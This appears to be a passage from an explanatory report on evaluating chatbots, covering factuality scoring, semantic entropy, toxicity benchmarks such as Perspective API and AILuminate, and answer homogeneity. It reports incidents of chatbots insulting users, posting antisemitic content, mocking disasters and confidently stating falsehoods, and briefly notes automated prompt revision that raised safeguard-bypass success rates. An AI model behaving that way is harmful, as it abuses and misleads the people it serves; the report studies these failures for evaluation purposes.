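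SAFE's results feed into a score that rewards both correctness and detail. The evaluator first decides how many facts, K, a good answer should contain. Suppose K is 64 and an answer has 50 facts, of which the search results support 40. The answer's precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/64, or 62.5%. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, about 70%. A very short answer would score badly even if all its facts were supported, because its recall would be low.

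Counting claims produces much lower error rates than counting whole answers. If a model gets 2% of its claims wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer with 50 claims contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Two evaluators could accurately report error rates of 2% and 64% for the same answers. The lower figure is more useful to a reader who wants one fact from the text, and the higher one to an editor who has to approve all of it.

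Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. In a long answer, the model can leave out details it doesn't know, such as a date, but it also has more chances to make errors.

### Self-contradiction and semantic entropy

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can indicate how likely its answer is to be correct, even without a reference answer. Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that the more often a model gave its most frequent answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, so an answer that appeared in 70 of 100 attempts would be right about 70% of the time. When the researchers instead asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

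Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching their text, which works for names and dates but separates "Paris" from the full sentence "It's Paris", although they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning instead. Two answers go in the same group if a language model classifies each as implying the other in the context of the question. The main experiments used ten answers, sampled at a temperature of 1. The entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out the answers are, where p is the share of answers in each group.

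The standard version calculates p from the probabilities that the model gave to its answers. A simpler version just counts the answers, so it also works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. Suppose ten answers about the museum's founder fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. With natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats, the entropy is:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

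Ten answers with the same meaning form one group with p = 1, so the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten different names would give the maximum entropy for ten answers, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. A developer can have the chatbot abstain or search for a source when the entropy exceeds a chosen cutoff.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biomedical questions and mathematical word problems. They measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Asking the model how likely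 its answer was to be true gave 0.698.

An AUROC of 0.790 means the method still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. Some mistakes come from how it groups answers by meaning. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation. These experiments used older open models such as Llama 2, so the figures may not hold for current models.

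The researchers also adapted the method to longer text. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but few other biographies online, and split the text into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model generated questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy across those answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

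The researchers' narrow definition of confabulation leaves out misconceptions learned from training data, consistent failures of reasoning and false answers that a model gives because training rewarded them. Semantic entropy misses such errors when the model repeats them. If the chatbot wrongly names Anna Berg as the founder all ten times, the entropy is 0. If it names her nine times and the real founder once, the entropy is 0.33 nats, far below the 1.03 of the earlier example. A cutoff between those two values would accept the false name and reject the earlier answers, even if the name given five times was right.

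The reported AUROC of 0.790 reflects this weakness, because Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer in their tests, including the consistent ones. They therefore regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulation as they define it. Under the broader definition, which includes any confident falsehood, it is the method's performance on those tasks. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help, since it would push the entropy towards 0 without correcting any errors.

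### Scores in late 2026

Models have improved greatly on AA-Omniscience. In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores. Even so, the best net score in early December 2026 was 67.

The table combines published figures with ones that follow from them. "About" marks a calculated value.

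| Model | Test version and date | Accuracy | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original, November 2025 | 36% | About 31% | About 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original, September 2026 | 67% | About 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1, December 2026 | 79% | About 12% | About 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, December 2026 | At most about 65% | At most about 4% | 4% | At most 64 |

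Fable 5.2 ranks first for accuracy and net score, but its hallucination rate is far above Gemini 4 Carbon's, the lowest of all. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and it abstains or gives a partial answer on the other nine. So when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon almost never gives a wrong answer in those cases, but it gets fewer questions right. Its net score is outside the top three, at 64 or less, which with a 4% hallucination rate implies an accuracy of about 65% or lower.

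A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model can reach a rate of 1% by declining to answer nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong. In December, a small model called LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%. In September, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44.

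Newer models sometimes have higher hallucination rates without being less reliable overall. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1's rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, while its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, and the net score stayed level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than its predecessor, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

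The Fable scores also include answers from a weaker model, because Anthropic's safeguards redirect some requests to it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions for Fable 5, and the December entries for Fable 5.2 carry a similar "fallback" label. The Fable 5.2 scores therefore reflect what a customer would experience, but they don't measure only what Fable 5.2 itself can recall.

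### Good at recall, poor at grounding

A model can also rank well on one kind of test and badly on another. The FACTS results from December 2025 cover earlier models, but they include the same 15 models on both memory and grounding. The memory test, FACTS Parametric, consists of short questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and the model must answer them without searching.

| Model | Memory (rank of 15) | Grounding in a document (rank of 15) |
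|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% (1st) | 69% (4th) |
| OpenAI o3 | 57% (4th) | 36% (14th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% (9th) | 70% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% (10th) | 62% (5th) |

Abstention explains only a little of the difference between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Opus abstained on 14% of the memory questions and o3 on 2%, but o3 also recalled more. Of the questions each model attempted, o3 answered 58% correctly and Opus 36%. The grounding test supplies the facts, so weaker recall doesn't lower a model's score on it.

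Cheng and colleagues don't explain why o3 did so badly on grounding. It may have added facts from memory that the document didn't contain, in which case the response would fail even if those facts were true. Evasive or incomplete responses could also have lowered the score. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator would need separate figures for unsupported claims and disqualified responses. The grounding column is more relevant to someone choosing a model to summarise contracts, and the memory column is more relevant to someone who wants answers without a source.

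Even two memory tests can give different results. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly but only 31% of those in FACTS Parametric, whereas Gemini 3 Pro got 54% and 76%. The tests cover different subjects, with AA-Omniscience concentrating on professional knowledge and FACTS Parametric on things that many people look up, such as musicians and athletes. Google's methods for FACTS may also have helped its own model. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers using search and grades the responses. Human annotators verified the answers, and a panel of judges from three companies produced the same ranking. The matching ranking is good evidence against bias in the grading, but it doesn't rule out bias in the choice of questions.

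## How does toxic output arise, and how is it scored?

Whether text is toxic depends on a social norm, and many disputes about toxicity scores are about which norm to use. Degrading sexual imagery and polite help with a crime are separate problems from toxicity. A language model learns abusive language from its training data, and a user's prompt, a developer's instructions or further training can make abusive output more likely.

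### How a model comes to write abuse

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) tested five early language models that had no safety training. Without a prompt, every model produced at least one text in 100 attempts that Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some harmless prompts also led every model to produce abusive text. Some of these prompts contained an opening quotation mark or words such as "full of", probably because people on the web often follow them with an insult.

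One of the models, CTRL, can imitate a chosen kind of source. When it imitated Wikipedia, its unprompted text was much less toxic. After a prompt from the wider web, its text was nearly as toxic as that of the other models, so a cleaner source of training text gives only limited protection.

Further training can make a model more or less toxic. Gehman and colleagues continued the training of GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents, then had it complete harmless prompts 25 times each. Before this training, 48% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. The share rose to 77% after training on toxic documents and fell to 23% after training on non-toxic ones. GPT-2 had no safeguards, so the experiment doesn't show how easily further training could damage a modern chatbot's safeguards. But it supports NIST's advice to test a model again after fine-tuning.

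Users can ask for abusive text outright or disguise the request, for instance by giving a false reason for wanting it. In March 2016, users drew racist messages from Tay, Microsoft's chatbot on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew Tay within about a day and blamed a coordinated attack.

Developers steer a chatbot with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the program places before the user's messages. The same system prompt usually applies to every conversation, so one badly chosen line can affect all users at once.

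### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). That day xAI said it was removing posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025).

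xAI gave its full explanation a few days later. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes the company as saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions. These made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports.

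In this account, old instructions changed Grok's behaviour, and users' posts supplied extremist text for it to follow. The claim about the model is harder to accept. Instructions only change how probable each output is, and a model with strong safety training should resist instructions that lead towards praise of Hitler. The model's training therefore matters even if the update triggered Grok's posts.

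Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Testing the same model with each change alone would show which mattered more, but outsiders cannot run that test. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that xAI publishes its system prompts but little about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

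xAI had promised better controls after an earlier case that year, in which Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, it then restricted such changes, planned constant monitoring and undertook to publish the prompt. Publication lets outsiders read the official instructions, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal old ones that enter through other code.

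xAI blamed the same unauthorised change for an answer in which Grok doubted that Hitler's regime had killed six million Jews. That answer was a confabulation as well as hateful, since the historical evidence for the figure is overwhelming.

### Insults and mockery in 2026

In January 2026, Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao insulted users who had asked for changes to computer code, apparently without provocation, using phrases such as "jerk" and "get lost", according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026). Tencent called this a rare malfunction unrelated to user actions or human intervention. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) adds that one user reported two abusive replies within two hours.

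In February, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year image. After he revised the request several times, Yuanbao produced an image with an obscene insult in place of the greeting. Tencent blamed abnormal outputs during "multi-turn interactions", according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

A rare random error could explain a single insult. If a service gave ten million answers a day and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being abusive, it would insult about ten people a day. But two independent errors of this kind would be very unlikely to reach the same person within two hours, so something in the conversation probably raised the chance. A model generates each reply from all the text so far, so a frustrated message or an earlier insult can make the next insult more likely. Tencent's reference to multi-turn interactions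 fits this explanation.

In March 2026, Grok responded to users' prompts with posts that mocked the Hillsborough stadium disaster, the Munich air disaster and the death of the footballer Diogo Jota. *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* (Vurley, 2026) reports that X opened an investigation after Liverpool and Manchester United demanded that it remove the posts. According to *X Investigates Grok After Offensive Posts on Hillsborough and Munich*, by the aggregator Particle News, users had explicitly asked for "vulgar" content. An X executive told members of parliament that the company had acted on the posts and that engineers were working to prevent more.

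According to DIGIT, when people complained about the claims against Liverpool fans, Grok replied that the claims weren't hate speech under UK law because football fans are not a protected group. The posts were abusive whatever their legal status. Whether a test would count them as toxic depends on its definition of toxicity, and the two best-known tests would probably classify them differently.

### What a Perspective score measures

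Mockery of a stadium disaster easily fits Perspective API's definition of toxicity, which covers rude comments that drive people from a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data.

Hartmann and colleagues question whether toxicity drives people away. They cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the raters whose judgements trained the classifier could label a comment toxic for either reason. The definition also fits chatbots awkwardly, because a person who asks a chatbot a question alone has no discussion to leave.

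Gehman and colleagues treat the Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. But Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, normalised the scores on comments that were half toxic and half harmless, and real collections usually contain far less toxic text. The score also doesn't measure severity, so a text scoring 0.9 isn't necessarily more hateful than one scoring 0.6.

Suppose that only 2% of the texts a researcher collects are toxic, and that one of them scores 0.7, a cutoff that some studies use. If the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble Jigsaw's, the odds that this one is toxic are:

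(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.048

That is a probability of about 4.5%. A researcher who labels every text above 0.7 as toxic could therefore overstate how common toxicity is.

Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, so a long chatbot answer that ends in an insult could get a low score. It receives no information about who wrote the text or to whom, so it could give a high score to a history teacher's quotation of a slur.

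### RealToxicityPrompts: the worst of 25 attempts

Gehman and colleagues built the most influential test that uses Perspective. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They cut each sentence in half and had each model continue the first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective then scored the continuations.

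The test produces two figures. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If a test had only two prompts, with highest scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.5 and the toxicity probability 50%.

| Model | Expected maximum, harmless prompts | At least one toxic result, harmless prompts | At least one toxic result, toxic prompts |
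|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL | 0.52 | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL imitating Wikipedia | 0.49 | 44% | 82% |

These percentages look alarming partly because each prompt gets 25 chances to go wrong. If every output has a 2% chance of being toxic and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one toxic result is:

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

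A developer whose chatbot answers millions of people has good reason to care about the worst of many attempts. For one user with one question, the 2% is more relevant, but it can't be calculated from the toxicity probability. GPT-3's 50% could mean that every harmless prompt had about a 2.7% chance of producing toxic text on each attempt. It could also mean that half the prompts always produced toxic text and the other half never did. The share of all outputs that are toxic would distinguish the two cases, since it would be about 2.7% in the first and 50% in the second.

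The number of attempts also affects comparisons between remedies. Gehman and colleagues tested a method called PPLM, which steers GPT-2 away from toxic text as it writes. It reduced the toxicity probability for harmless prompts from 48% to 17%, the lowest figure in the study. But PPLM was so slow that they drew only ten continuations per prompt. If all prompts were equally risky, ordinary GPT-2 would also have scored lower with ten attempts:

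1 − (1 − 0.48)^(10/25) ≈ 23%

Prompts differ in risk, so the true figure for ten attempts is probably between 23% and 48%. PPLM may still have helped, but by less than the published comparison suggests. The simpler method of banning a list of swearwords and slurs only lowered the toxicity probability to 43%, so much of the text that Perspective marks as toxic evidently contains no banned words.

Perspective was also less reliable on machine-written text. The researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs.

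### Dialect, identity and the choice of raters

Some of Perspective's errors affect particular groups. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Gehman and colleagues warned that toxicity detectors also overestimate toxicity in African American English, which they attribute partly to reliance on individual words. The same word may be an insult in one community and a friendly greeting in another, and a classifier that relies mainly on individual words will miss the difference. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also often misses hatred that uses no slur and depends on background knowledge.

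These errors distort comparisons between models. If two chatbots are equally polite, but one replies in African American English to users who write in it, that chatbot could get a higher toxicity score. A developer who chose the model with the lower score would then select against the dialect.

The raters behind a classifier matter as much as the words it reads. People's backgrounds and beliefs influence what they call toxic, especially in borderline cases, and *ModelCitizens* found that members of a targeted group and outsiders can differ in either direction. Imagine a comment that 80% of group members and 40% of outsiders consider toxic. If outsiders make up nine tenths of the raters, the overall share is:

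0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 44%

With the proportions reversed, the share is 76%. At a cutoff of 50%, the comment counts as harmless with the first group of raters and toxic with the second, although nobody has changed their mind. An average also hides that most of the people the comment targets object to it.

Google never documented who Perspective's raters were, so although outsiders can measure the higher scores for African American English, they can't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused them. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to publish information about its raters and to report disagreement between groups instead of averaging it away.

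### Rankings that changed after an update

Google retrained Perspective from time to time without announcing every update, so the same text could get different scores in different years. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). The number of full sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

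They also rescored outputs from HELM, a Stanford benchmark that then covered 37 language models. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of outputs that Perspective marks as toxic. Rescoring 13 models led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although its text was the same.

The ranks exaggerate the change because the models' scores were very close together. After the rescoring, the 23rd and 34th models were only about one percentage point apart. The least toxic models hardly moved. The update disrupted fine distinctions in the middle of the table more than the broad difference between good and bad models.

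Many researchers made the problem worse by using the 2020 labels to divide prompts into toxic and harmless ones while scoring new outputs with the current version. The current version rated nearly half of the "toxic" prompts as harmless, and these presumably provoked less abuse. Pozzobon and colleagues found that mixing versions made models look less toxic than they did when both scores came from the same version.

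*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) explains that its researchers chose a classifier with well-known limitations over newer ones that might be better but were largely unproven. That choice makes sense for a single comparison, but over several years it works only if the classifier stays the same or users know when it changes.

### What replaces Perspective

Perspective will close at the end of 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to rescore text with it. According to the closing notice, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. The notice offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to score new text. The table summarises Hartmann and colleagues' assessment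 of the main alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open source, so users can keep one version | Trained on Jigsaw's data; marks swearing as toxic whatever the intent; seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free, with 13 categories | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Users can write their own definition into the prompt | Results depend on the prompt, and few researchers keep track of its versions |

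According to Hartmann and colleagues, none of these tools has both a fixed, identifiable version and a clear definition of what it measures. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers that users can inspect and preserve. Anyone who uses a judge model should publish its settings and full instructions.

The alternatives also disagree with one another. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes how two of the school's researchers, Fasching and Lelkes, compared systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences. Some sentences paired a slur with praise, such as a statement that all members of a group are great people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Both policies are defensible, but a model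 that often quotes slurs would score much worse under the first.

### AILuminate: twelve hazards and a panel of judges

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, replaces the general idea of toxicity with a written standard for each kind of harmful answer. *AILuminate* (2025), the technical report on its first version, describes 12 hazard categories in three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
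- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, intellectual property and privacy
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice without a disclaimer.

Only the hate category corresponds closely to toxicity. A response violates the standard if it demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. The standard allows contempt for someone's profession, politics or criminal record, discussions of hateful views for educational purposes, and hateful remarks by characters in a story. The history teacher's chatbot could therefore quote the slur on a 1920s poster and pass. But Grok's mockery of football fans and Yuanbao's "get lost" would probably pass too, so a museum that wants its chatbot to be polite needs another test.

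The benchmark has 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. MLCommons keeps the official half secret so that developers can't train on it. Each half contains 1,000 prompts per category. The prompts imitate two kinds of user with harmful or vulnerable intentions. One asks directly, and the other knows a little about safeguards and might give a misleading reason for asking. The benchmark doesn't cover expert attackers who adapt their prompts to a particular model.

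Several evaluator models jointly judge each response. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on responses labelled by majority vote among three people. Others are general language models given detailed instructions. Using several evaluators reduces the risk of bias towards models from one evaluator's developer. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their judgments, because a developer could use the same panel to filter its own model's responses and get a perfect score. As a result, outsiders can't check the evaluators as they could check an open classifier.

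MLCommons tuned the panel to miss as few violations as possible, so the panel wrongly flags many acceptable responses. The technical report says that the grading system largely cancels this error, because the panel treats the reference system in the same way. A simple example shows why it can't cancel it completely. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 hateful responses to 1,000 prompts and the reference gives 60. The chatbot's true rate is a third of the reference's. If the panel catches every violation and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable responses, it reports 69 violations for the chatbot and 107 for the reference:

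69 / 107 ≈ 0.64

The chatbot now appears to have nearly two thirds as many violations as the reference, which would lower its grade from Very Good to Good.

### What the grades mean

The reference comes from the two safest models that have openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons takes the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard, then divides a system's percentage of violating responses by the reference's percentage. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit.

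MLCommons doesn't state the reference's score for hate, but the grade boundaries on its charts imply one. The implied score is about 11% violating responses in its *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* and about 33% in its draft Chinese test, *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*.

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Hate, English | Hate, draft Chinese |
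|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit of 0.1% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half | Up to 5.6% | Up to 16.5% |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times | 5.6% to 16.7% | 16.5% to 49.4% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 16.7% to 33.3% | 49.4% to 98.7% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Over 33.3% | Over 98.7% |

A grade of "Good" thus rates a chatbot relative to its competitors. A chatbot could give violating responses to one in seven English hate prompts and still earn it. Ordinary users would see far fewer violating responses, because the prompts are designed to provoke hatred and the judges flag too much. A hospital or school should still ask for the percentage of violating responses as well as the grade.

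### Recent results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists overall English grades for 15 systems. None is Excellent, and four are Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small Gemma 2 9b. Eight are Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two are Fair, and one, the research model OLMo, is Poor. These models date from 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the list is little help for choosing a chatbot in late 2026.

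The list does show that a filter can improve a model's rating: Mistral Large is rated Fair alone and Good with Mistral's output moderation. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026) describes an audit that looks for the same effect in consumer products. The audit compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through developer access and through the public website, and treats the difference as the safety that the consumer version adds.

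The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers either prohibit such tests or asked MLCommons to omit the results. xAI makes Grok and Tencent makes Yuanbao, two chatbots whose failures became public through users' posts and screenshots.

Systems perform worse when users try to bypass their safeguards. MLCommons has a draft benchmark that rewrites its prompts to do this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that nearly every system's score fell on it, some by a full grade or more, though MLCommons does not name the systems. A fixed list of prompts also can't measure the effect of repeated revision. A preliminary study in the *AILuminate* report found that an automated program could raise a prompt's success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

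HELM now has a separate safety suite that covers newer models. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores from November 2025, where 1 is the best. The averages were 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.84 for Grok-4. Most of the difference between GPT-5 and Grok-4 comes from one of the five tests, HarmBench, on which GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok-4 scored 0.40. Their scores on each of the other four differed by at most 0.08. None of these averages is a toxicity score, because HarmBench covers harassment and misinformation among other harms, and the rest of the suite includes bias, self-harm and excessive refusals.

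### Languages other than English

Toxicity tests are weaker outside English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. It made the opposite mistake with German text, rating it more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A chatbot could therefore look safer in Hindi than in German because of the classifier alone.

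The chatbots' responses also differ by language. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports on a study by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The study found that the most widely used chatbots, "without exception", were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Failing to challenge a hateful claim is less serious than inventing one, but users who ask whether the claim is true may still end up believing it.

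Training is a likely explanation. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they use only a handful of languages with plenty of digital text. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The document is about weapons and cyberattacks, but a model trained to refuse mainly in English could have the same gap with hateful content.

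MLCommons publishes AILuminate results in English and French, and its website is inconsistent about whether the Chinese version is ready. Some prompts for other languages are machine translations revised by people, which can miss local insults. For Hindi, MLCommons therefore also commissioned 1,000 hate prompts from Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that wrote them with social workers, psychologists and journalists.

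Grades can't be compared between languages because each test has its own reference. A chatbot that gave violating responses to 15% of hate prompts would be graded Good in English but Very Good in the draft Chinese test. A low percentage can also mislead if the model understands the language poorly. In a pilot study with images and text in several languages, MLCommons found that some open models were "safe by accident" because they misunderstood harmful requests and so gave harmless answers. Such a model could give harmful answers more often if it learned the language better.

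## Why do models give such similar answers?

A single chatbot can give similar answers each time it gets the same request, and so can different chatbots. If a museum's chatbot keeps writing the same poem about the founder, the staff could try other chatbots, but that helps only if their poems are substantially different.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of similarity. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, for things such as slogans, stories and ideas. In the main test, each of 25 models answered 100 of these requests, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

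When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different requests. Some wording was identical across models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a collection of iPhone cases, and two Qwen models gave the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

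In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because two metaphors about time share a subject, length and format even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Using the original answers from 43 models, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they decided which ideas differed.

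Part of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Models therefore do repeat ideas, but a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two particular answers express the same idea.

The two teams also describe the time metaphors differently. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The rest made many different comparisons, each of them rare. If anything, this is more uniform than two groups, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

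### Compared with people

Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared models' answers with people's without using embeddings. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word answers. For 20 of the categories, older published surveys record which answer people gave first. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's.

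With one vote per model, the models' answers were as concentrated as if they had 2.2 equally popular options per category, compared with 8.9 for people. The people were US students in about 2004, so a broader group would probably vary more. But the 20 categories lean towards ones with an obvious answer, which makes the models look more uniform than they are across all 96 categories.

The answer that models share isn't always the one most people give. When asked to name a country, two thirds of the students named the United States, but the models did so in only two of 820 answers. Models also tend to share a second choice, so avoiding their favourite adds little variety. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Someone who asks three chatbots for independent suggestions may well get the same one from all of them.

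### Four ways to measure variety

One-word answers are easy to compare, but longer ones require a decision about which differences count. Suppose that two chatbots each write four metaphors about time:

- **Chatbot A:** "Time is a river." "Hours flow like water." "Our days drift downstream." "Minutes stream past us."
- **Chatbot B:** "Time is a river." "Time is a thief." "Time is a teacher." "Time is a fire."

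The simplest measure is the number of distinct answers, which is four for both. It works well for single words, but longer texts that differ only by a comma count as distinct answers.

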